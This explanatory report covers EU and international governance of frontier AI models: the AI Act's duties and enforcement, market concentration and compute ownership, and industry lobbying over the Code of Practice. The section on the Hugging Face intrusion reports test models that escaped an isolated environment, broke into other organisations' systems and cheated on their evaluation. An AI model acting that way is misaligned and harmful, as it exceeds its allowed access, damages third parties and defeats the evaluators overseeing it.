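# Supranational AI governance and corporate control of frontier models

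## What supranational bodies are and who controls frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly American, train these models, and a slightly different group of companies owns the data centres where the models run. Governments have responded partly through national law and partly through bodies that span countries: the European Union, the United Nations, the Council of Europe, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries that researches economic policy and sets standards), the G7 group of large democracies, and a series of AI summits that began in 2023. These bodies differ greatly in what they can make a company do.

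### Which bodies can bind a company

One test sorts them. Can the body put a legal duty on a company directly, without a national parliament acting in between?

The EU is supranational because its member states have transferred part of their lawmaking power to it. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an EU regulation applies in every member state without any national law, while a directive requires the states to legislate. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is a regulation, so a San Francisco developer that sells into the EU has duties under it whether or not France or Germany passes a law of its own. These duties are tied to the European market, so a model that a company keeps inside its own laboratories abroad largely escapes them.

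The UN is intergovernmental, which means that states cooperate through it and its decisions affect companies only if states act on them domestically. This is true even of Security Council decisions, the strongest the UN can take. When the Council puts a company on a sanctions list, member states have to freeze its assets. The UN has attempted much less on AI. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) points to the wording of the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024. The states committed to keeping their digital legislation in line with international law, but they only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

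| Body | Kind | Main product on AI | Can it bind a company directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Supranational | AI Act (2024) | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Council of Europe | Intergovernmental | Framework Convention on AI (2024) | No; only through the laws of states that ratify |
| United Nations | Intergovernmental | Global Digital Compact (2024); a scientific panel that first met in July 2026 | No |
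| OECD | Intergovernmental | AI principles and policy research | No |
| G7 | Informal | Principles and a code of conduct | No |
| AI summits | Informal | Declarations and company pledges | No; companies sign by choice |

Among the bodies that cannot bind developers directly, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, comes closest to doing so. Its AI convention is a treaty, so states that ratify it take on legal obligations, whereas endorsing a G7 text creates none. Developers have no obligations under the convention until those states legislate. The G7 and the AI summits have no founding treaty or lawmaking power, and their agendas change with the host. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, focused on safety. By 2025 the summit was called "AI Action", and Chesterman writes that many attendees found it closer to a trade show.

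Membership is a separate problem from legal force. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven leading international initiatives and found that only the seven G7 countries belonged to all of them, while a hundred other states belonged to none.

### Five decisions

"Control" of a frontier model is too vague to measure, so it helps to break it into the choices that somebody has to make.

1. What to train. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had a model in the top three of a popular ranking. The choice to build it lay with Musk and his company.
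2. With what safeguards. In early 2026 Anthropic fell out publicly with the US Department of Defense after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that the military not use the Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.
3. When to release. OpenAI put out seven updates in the 20 months after GPT-4 appeared, several of them shortly after a rival had taken first place in that ranking.
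4. Who gets access. OpenAI let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before their competitors could. Meta gave its Llama models away, but under a licence that shut out companies with 700 million or more monthly users.
5. Where it runs. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic most of its from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database kept by a research group that tracks the industry. The host, the company whose data centres run the model, shares in this decision.

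A developer that publishes a model's trained parameters (an open-weight release) permanently gives up most of its control over who uses the model and where it runs. But the developer alone still decides what to train and when to release it.

### Concentration is a different thing

Market concentration is the degree to which a few companies hold most of a market. It matters because forecasts of large productivity gains from AI assume broad access to powerful, affordable tools, as the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) points out. That access depends largely on markets staying open to newcomers.

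The standard measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

$$HHI = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ is the share of firm $i$ in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and $n$ equal firms score $10{,}000/n$. Take four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30 and the index rises to 3,400. (The rise is always twice the product of the merging shares, here 2 × 20 × 10.) The US merger guidelines of 2023 set the line for a "highly concentrated" market at 1,800.

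The concentration index is easy to calculate, but it is hard to decide whether to group sales by seller or by developer. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra 2024), an economic study of the market for AI models, reproduces an estimate that 39 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 went to ChatGPT, 30 percent to Microsoft and 7 percent to Google DeepMind. Counting those three as separate sellers gives an index of 2,470, before adding smaller firms. But Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models, so grouping sales by developer gives OpenAI 69 percent and raises the index above 4,800.

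Even a well-chosen index is a poor guide to who makes the five decisions. Korinek and Vipra describe a market with one clear technical leader in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4. Customers had far more choice and power had spread from one company to several, but no public body had gained any say over what those laboratories trained or how they tested it.

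Control of frontier models can also shift without any change in market share. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the parameters of certain advanced closed models. If enforced, the rule would have let the US government veto where those models could run, even if no developer lost a domestic customer. The next administration declined to enforce it.

More competition may leave each company with less freedom over when to release its models, because a laboratory that has just lost first place in a ranking has a reason to release early, whatever its testers want. This is a guess based on OpenAI's release pattern in 2023 and 2024, which has other possible explanations.

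### Why so few companies build frontier models

Korinek and Vipra start from the cost structure. Training a model is a large fixed cost, which the developer pays once. Adapting the model to a particular use costs much less, and running it costs little per answer. If $F$ is the fixed cost, $c$ the cost of producing one unit of text and $q$ the quantity sold, the average cost is

$$AC(q) = \frac{F}{q} + c$$

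which falls as $q$ grows. Their figures allow a rough illustration. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute (processing power) that went into training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. For running costs they use OpenAI's price at the time, which they put close to cost: about $10 per million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. A developer with those costs that sold one trillion tokens would need $140 per million to break even. One that sold a hundred trillion would need $11.30. The small firm cannot match that price however well it runs its servers.

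Those are economies of scale. The developer also benefits from economies of scope, because the same model can edit prose, check code and plan holidays, which spreads one training cost over many industries.

The fixed cost has also been climbing, with spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripling each year over the 15 years before the study. Three more years at that rate would turn $130 million into almost $4 billion, though this is an extrapolation, and developers seldom publish their actual costs. A market can support only about as many developers as its yearly profits, before training costs, can pay for. If training costs triple each year while those profits double, the number of developers it can support shrinks by a third every year. Korinek and Vipra call this a growing force towards natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. They add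 that the market is also growing, and that nobody knows whether it or the cost of training will grow faster.

Other forces are weaker or less certain. Network effects, which made Facebook more useful to each user as others joined, hardly apply to a chatbot. User data improves models somewhat, but if the returns to extra data diminish fast enough, a lagging company can gain more from it than the leader. Inertia also keeps people with the assistant they know. The most worrying mechanism is what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. A laboratory with better in-house models can use them to build the next generation sooner, and its lead may widen with each generation.

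In vertical integration, one company controls successive stages of production. Google, for example, designs its own chips, trains models on them using data from YouTube, and puts those models into Gmail. Integration can lower prices by removing a layer of markup, and it protects a developer from a supplier who raises prices once the developer has committed to its hardware. But an integrated company can also cut rivals off from chips, data or customers. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing competing models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use that position to cripple OpenAI. OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft by signing contracts with Oracle and CoreWeave.

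*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an early draft by Korinek and Vipra (2024), predicted two tiers, with a couple of firms holding market power at the frontier and many firms competing behind them. Seven months later, Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition at the frontier itself. The top two models were so close in users' ratings that the better one would win a head-to-head comparison only about 55 percent of the time, and OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in under 20 months. High fixed costs explain why a university or a mid-sized firm cannot compete at the frontier, but they do not imply that a single winner will emerge, and none had by late 2026.

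### Who holds the compute

Outsiders can count compute more accurately than other inputs, though still with wide margins of error. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed relative to Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of AI compute installed since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, including Chinese-made chips. All other countries, including the 27 EU states, share the remaining 18 percent or so. The EU, the only supranational body that can bind developers directly, therefore has relatively little of the hardware on its territory.

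China's share of the world's AI compute depends heavily on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which would be about a sixth of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That fraction is approximate because the two totals come from different methods, but on either estimate China's share is well below the American one.

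Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. The chip supply is also concentrated. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

Using compute is different from owning it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute was available to five large US developers in December 2025. The last two columns of the table show a concentration index calculated from those estimates.

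| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 10.0% | 101 |
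| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100% | 2,219 |

An index of 2,219 is above the American threshold for high concentration, but five equal firms would score 2,000, so most of the score comes from counting only five firms. Adding the Chinese laboratories would lower it. The index also treats the five firms as independent, but Anthropic rents computing capacity from Google, its competitor, and both now rent from SpaceX. A company that trains models and also hosts a rival may have leverage over that rival, which market shares don't measure.

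The five together use about a third of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest goes to uses such as advertising and recommendation systems, or to smaller cloud customers. A rule on who may own data centres would therefore affect much besides frontier models. It could also miss OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, because they own very little of the hardware they use.

### Do states or companies have the upper hand?

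Chesterman's October 2026 essay reviews *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. Chesterman mainly objects to the book's use of "we", which appears more than 400 times, at first as shorthand and soon also in calls to action, and asks who the word refers to. States can close markets, withhold chips and impose costs on firms. A few private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Each side has a kind of power the other lacks, and neither has much reason to use its own for a common end.

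His best evidence comes from the United States, where the government has the power to control frontier models but its use of that power depends on who is in office. US chip export controls show that a state can restrict who can train these models. But the government also adopted controls on model parameters and abandoned them within months. The Trump administration, worried about cyberattacks, provided for official review of models before release, but it made the review voluntary and classified the benchmarking.

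The essay relies on examples and measures nothing, and it uses "states" too broadly. Nearly all the coercive power it describes belongs to one government, and a country with no chip industry and a small market has hardly any. The reasoning also has a gap, since whether a decision starts inside a firm matters less than whether anyone outside can refuse it. Drug companies, too, decide in private which molecules to develop, but nobody concludes that medicines are beyond public control, because a regulator has to approve a drug before it goes on sale.

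In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) reject the view that states and AI companies are simply in a contest for power. They identify four kinds of relationship, since either side can strengthen or weaken the other, and give an example of each. The EU's digital laws weaken companies. Meta's platforms weakened states when Russian operators used them to interfere in American elections. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, strengthens its government because public services and surveillance systems use its models, which censor political topics as Chinese rules require. The second Trump administration strengthened American developers by repealing its predecessor's safety order and backing Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX to spend up to $500 billion on US data centres.

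The DeepSeek and Stargate cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies simply gain the power states lose. But Singh and Reuel acknowledge that their scheme lacks a measure of power and omits how each side later reacts. A single policy can also fit two of their categories. American export controls, for example, weaken Nvidia by reducing its sales in China but strengthen American developers by shielding them from Chinese competitors.

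Adding up the power on each side is probably hopeless, because both can gain power from the same bargain. A government might get early access to a model in a deal that gives the developer electricity and chips. Individual decisions are easier to follow. One can ask whether a law, code, treaty or subsidy shifts control over training, safeguards, release, access or location, and whether that control goes to a supranational body, the developer's home government, a host government, a rival or no one.

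## How the EU AI Act supervises model developers

Most of the EU's AI Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as hiring tools or chatbots, but its fifth chapter covers the models they are built on. Developers have had duties under that chapter since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026 and acts through its AI Office.

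### Which models the law covers

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that wording is hard to apply to a real model, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a rough numerical test. A model normally qualifies if its developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A compact variant still counts if the larger model behind it passed the test, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

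The duties begin when a company places the model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can do this through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an app. Some internal use also counts, such as when a company needs the model to provide a service to its customers.

Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because of systemic risk, which the European Commission defines as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day. Under the current wording of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts.

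A common rule of thumb shows what the threshold means:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds it.

Very few models exceeded this figure when negotiators settled on it in 2023, but it is now low. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about a month, and the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI would reach it in roughly four hours. The threshold therefore covers many models that are well behind the leaders. The Commission can raise it without a new law,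 but had not done so by late July 2026. A developer can also contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that a model will cross it. Developers plan their compute in advance, so they often know this before training ends. The Commission can therefore hear about a frontier model before it is finished, but the notification does not give the Commission a right to object.

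### What developers have to do

Article 53 sets out the basic duties of model developers, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
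| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy on EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative (developers outside the EU) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
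| Secure the model and its hardware against attack | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks that include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over the model. Most large developers show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025.

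The open-source exemption applies only if the developer publishes the model's parameters and lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The guidelines rule out licences that restrict use above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licence did. Models with systemic risk are not exempt, so the developer of an open-weight frontier model has the same duties as the developer of a closed one.

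Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This extension matters less each month, because developers replace their leading models quickly and models released since August 2025 do not qualify for it.

### From a request to a fine

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer released a model without properly testing whether it could break into computer systems.

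The case would normally start with a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, the Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, list the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of fines for wrong or misleading answers. In this example, it would ask for the developer's test results and risk assessment.

If the answers fall short, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint outside experts. A warning from the Scientific Panel can also trigger an evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules, allows evaluators to access the model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission may even require the developer to switch off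 its logs so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators try. The Commission can also specify how fast the model must respond, so it can run demanding tests without its own data centre.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with a neglected duty or reduce a serious risk. Its strongest options are to restrict the model's availability in the EU or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. The Commission and the developer may first hold a "structured dialogue". If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

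A recall works only for a closed model, since a developer cannot take back an open-weight one that people have already downloaded.

To impose a fine, the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply and can see the documents behind the findings. The Commission may use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings. In an urgent case, it may also block a model from the market if it finds, on a first look, that the developer broke the law. This is the closest the EU comes to a power to stop a launch.

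The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes. If $T$ is turnover in euros, then

$$F_{max} = \max(15{,}000{,}000,\; 0.03\,T)$$

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies.

| Worldwide turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum fine | Fine as share of turnover |
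|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion | 3% |

Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, above €9 billion. He also gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for developers that ignore an information request or refuse access. This appears to be a mistake, since Article 101 sets a single ceiling for all these failings.

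The maximum fine is far larger relative to sales for a small developer, but the Commission has to weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, and a fine of three-quarters of a start-up's sales would be hard to justify. A well-funded laboratory could reach the frontier before it earns much. Because the maximum fine depends on sales, such a laboratory would risk at most €15 million, a small fraction of the $130 million spent on compute for Gemini Ultra in 2023.

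### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them.

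The requests fell into two groups. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies from the United States, Europe and Asia got questions about copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, these companies had neither published a proper summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

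Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", which caused some confusion. When the AI Office investigates an AI system rather than a model, a company may legally leave a "simple" request unanswered. But a model developer can be fined for failing to comply with a request under Article 91.

The Commission has since concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' computers during tests in the summer. Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and turned to formal requests, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI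 rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions. Explaining the request to journalists in Lisbon, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers did not always know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Her remarks point to a limit of the reporting duty, which is that developers can report only the incidents they notice.

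In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). It also asked about reports that newer models are technically harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) dates the companies' replies to 24 November, though no other outlet gives that date.

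Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing anonymous sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. That was still the position on 6 December, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

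In four months, the Commission has announced no formal proceedings, ordered no changes and fined nobody. This is not unusually slow. Christoph compares it with enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law, against X, within months of the rules taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

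### The Hugging Face intrusion and models before release

The case against OpenAI will be harder than an ordinary one because the model was under test when it did the damage.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running two models in an isolated environment for cybersecurity tests. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models found an unknown flaw in another company's software and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to cheat on their evaluation. According to ECO, they created more than 700 agents along the way. In the Anthropic incidents, a testing partner misconfigured an environment that was supposed to be a simulation, which gave Claude real internet access. Claude got into three organisations' systems, partly by exploiting weak passwords.

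Some lawyers think the Act does not apply to models before their release, and the text gives them a good deal of support. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development until a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) goes further. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that it excludes models that companies use for research or prototyping before release. On this reading, a model still being tested is not legally a general-purpose model, and its developer has no obligations to the EU for it.

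A Commission official said the Commission will not apply the Act's rules during testing, the Italian technology site Punto Informatico reported in October. But the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

This is a weak argument as it stands. A company places a model on the market by making it available, usually for money, and OpenAI did not offer Hugging Face anything. The timing is also awkward. If the duties begin when the model escapes, they begin when it is too late to carry out the most important one, which is to assess the risk in advance. And the effect on Europe was still uncertain in November, when the Commission was asking the companies which incidents had taken place there. (Article 2(8) does deny the exclusion to "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned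 trials of AI systems outside the laboratory. An accidental escape fits it badly.)

Bloomberg's sources mention a different and better supported theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from the *development* of a model as well as from its sale or use. The duty to notify can begin before training ends, which would make little sense if the law covered only released models. The preamble to the Act also supports this theory. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can avoid the duties for a model in its own systems if it uses the model purely internally, but that this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

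The lawyers respond that a preamble helps judges interpret a law but cannot override its articles. They add that Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and that the definition of that category excludes unreleased research models.

Much may therefore depend on which models OpenAI was selling at the time. Stan identifies one of the two models as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If people in Europe could already buy a version of Sol in July, the Commission can argue that OpenAI had a continuing duty to assess that model's risks, including those from OpenAI's own tests. The exclusion for research "before" release would then hardly fit Sol, though it would fit the other model much better if OpenAI had never released it.

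The theory based on risk assessment seems to offer the stronger case, but it would leave a large gap. A company that had never sold a model in Europe could test a dangerous one for months and have no obligations under the Act, even if the model harmed other people's computers. Ordinary laws against hacking and negligence would still apply. No court has ruled on any of this, and a company would almost certainly appeal a fine.

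### Thirty-six people

The AI Office's unit for evaluating frontier models had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 staff, out of more than 140 in the whole Office. Most of them have technical backgrounds. On either count, the unit has roughly one person for each company that received a request in August.

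Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph cites this figure and adds that the pool of independent evaluators is even smaller than the Office's staff. The procedural rules could shrink the pool further, because the Commission has to consider any contracts an expert has had with the developer or its rivals over at least the past 12 months. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

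The AI Office is supposed to get more staff, but not necessarily to supervise model developers. A paper from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, records the Commission's request for 53 extra full-time posts. The Commission wanted them for supervising certain AI systems, a role that amendments in 2026 added to the Office's work.

Headcount is a crude measure of the AI Office's capacity to supervise developers. The Office does not need as many researchers as OpenAI, just as a tax authority needs fewer accountants than the companies it audits. It can run tests on the developer's own infrastructure and call on the Scientific Panel and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. But a tax inspector can check a company's accounts against bank records, while the AI Office has few comparable independent records for frontier models. Three civil society groups make this point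 in an open letter summarised by Uuk. They argue that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

Since the August powers took effect, a developer that refuses to give the Commission access to a model risks a fine. Before then, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill when it wanted to look at a new model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes talks in which OpenAI was forthcoming and Anthropic less so, although Anthropic later offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. It is unclear whether 36 people can make good use of full access to a model's parameters, and the Commission has not announced any evaluation under Article 92 that would help to settle the question.

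Tips from outsiders could make up for some of the missing staff. The AI Office has opened three channels, which PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes in detail:

- Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain that the developer has breached Articles 53 to 55. They have to sign the complaint.
- Individuals and organisations can complain about AI systems that the Office supervises. They also have to identify themselves, and they cannot use this route for complaints about models.
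- People with a professional connection to a developer can report violations anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

Companies that build on a model often know a lot about its faults, but they have good reason not to complain to the AI Office. The developer is their supplier and may later be able to read the complaint in the case file. The anonymous reporting channel looks more promising for frontier models. An employee who watched a test go wrong knows things that the Office would not know to ask about in a request for information. The Commission has not said how many reports it has received through the channel.

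### What remains with the company

The Act affects safeguards most. A frontier developer must test its model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. But the law sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk and prescribes few specific tests. The developer first judges whether its model is safe enough, and the AI Office can challenge that judgement.

A developer still chooses when to release a model and doesn't need EU approval first. The Commission can block or withdraw a model only if it has found a breach or a serious risk, and it has not yet used these powers. Even so, a developer that knows it may have to hand over its test results has some reason to finish testing before launch.

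The AI Act barely limits what a company chooses to train. The company needs no permission to start a training run of any size. It must notify the Commission of a large run and respect EU copyright law when choosing data, but the Commission cannot refuse the project.

Developers also keep nearly all their control over access to their models. A developer must give technical information to the companies that build on its model, but it can choose those companies, set what they pay, and delay or refuse access to a competitor. Under these rules, only the Commission can demand access from outside, and only to evaluate the model.

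The Act's cybersecurity duty covers the physical infrastructure that the most capable models run on, so a developer must run such a model in a well-protected data centre. The data centre can be in any country and belong to anyone, including a rival.

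## How companies help write the detailed EU rules

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a frontier model to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, an instruction too short to enforce on its own. To test whether a model helps criminals break into computers, for example, somebody has to decide how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use, whether its refusals stay on and what score makes it too dangerous to release. These choices can settle the result in advance. A model that succeeds at a task once in fifty tries will usually look harmless if it is tested once, and will probably look dangerous if it is tested a hundred times.

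Lawmakers left such details out because testing methods change faster than the EU can amend a law. The details are instead set out in technical standards, which so far mainly concern finished AI systems, and in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Whoever writes these documents decides much of what the Act means in practice.

Developers have an information advantage when helping to write these rules. They have tested unreleased models and seen results they never published. They also know what each safeguard costs, so when a company says a test is impractical or would delay a launch by months, EU officials can seldom check the claim.

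### Capture by pressure and by dependence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. People often use the term more loosely, for any rule that a company likes. Under the paper's definition, lobbying that fails is not capture, nor is persuading officials to adopt a good rule.

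Companies can capture a regulator through pressure. They threaten to boycott a voluntary scheme, hire more lobbyists or ask their home government to complain, and officials give way even though they know what the public interest requires.

Companies can also influence the rules because officials depend on them for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, who in this field work largely for dominant companies with a stake in the answer. Officials then come to see the problem as the companies describe it, without anyone having to threaten or lie to them. To fix this, officials need their own testers, since publishing every lobbyist's meeting would do little to reduce their dependence.

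Researchers also disagree about whether regulatory capture would make rules stricter or weaker. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established firms want strict rules that keep newcomers out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether this fits the technology industry, where large firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about weak rules or none. In the dispute over the Code of Practice, the largest developers asked for a less demanding text, so the experts' worry is more relevant here.

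### Who drafted the Code of Practice

Independent experts, not companies, drafted the code of practice. The AI Office organised the work, and the experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired four working groups that started in September 2024. The chairs published a first draft that November, a second in December and a third in March 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited written comments until 30 March. The final text came out on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

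Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* gives the fullest account of who had access to the chairs. It draws on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders. Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl campaign against corporate lobbying, and they chose what to report, but many of the details are specific enough that the Commission could refute them if they were wrong.

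According to that account, the AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations. Model developers also got their own workshops with the chairs, and 15 US companies were nearly half of those invited. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources said these organisations never received the promised minutes. In the plenary meetings, they submitted questions beforehand, voted on one another's questions and could respond to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were possible.

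Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. The developers were indeed outnumbered, but a small group meeting the drafters in person can easily have more influence than hundreds of people muted on a video call. In their June opinion piece *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) objected that the Commission was again giving a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting neared its end.

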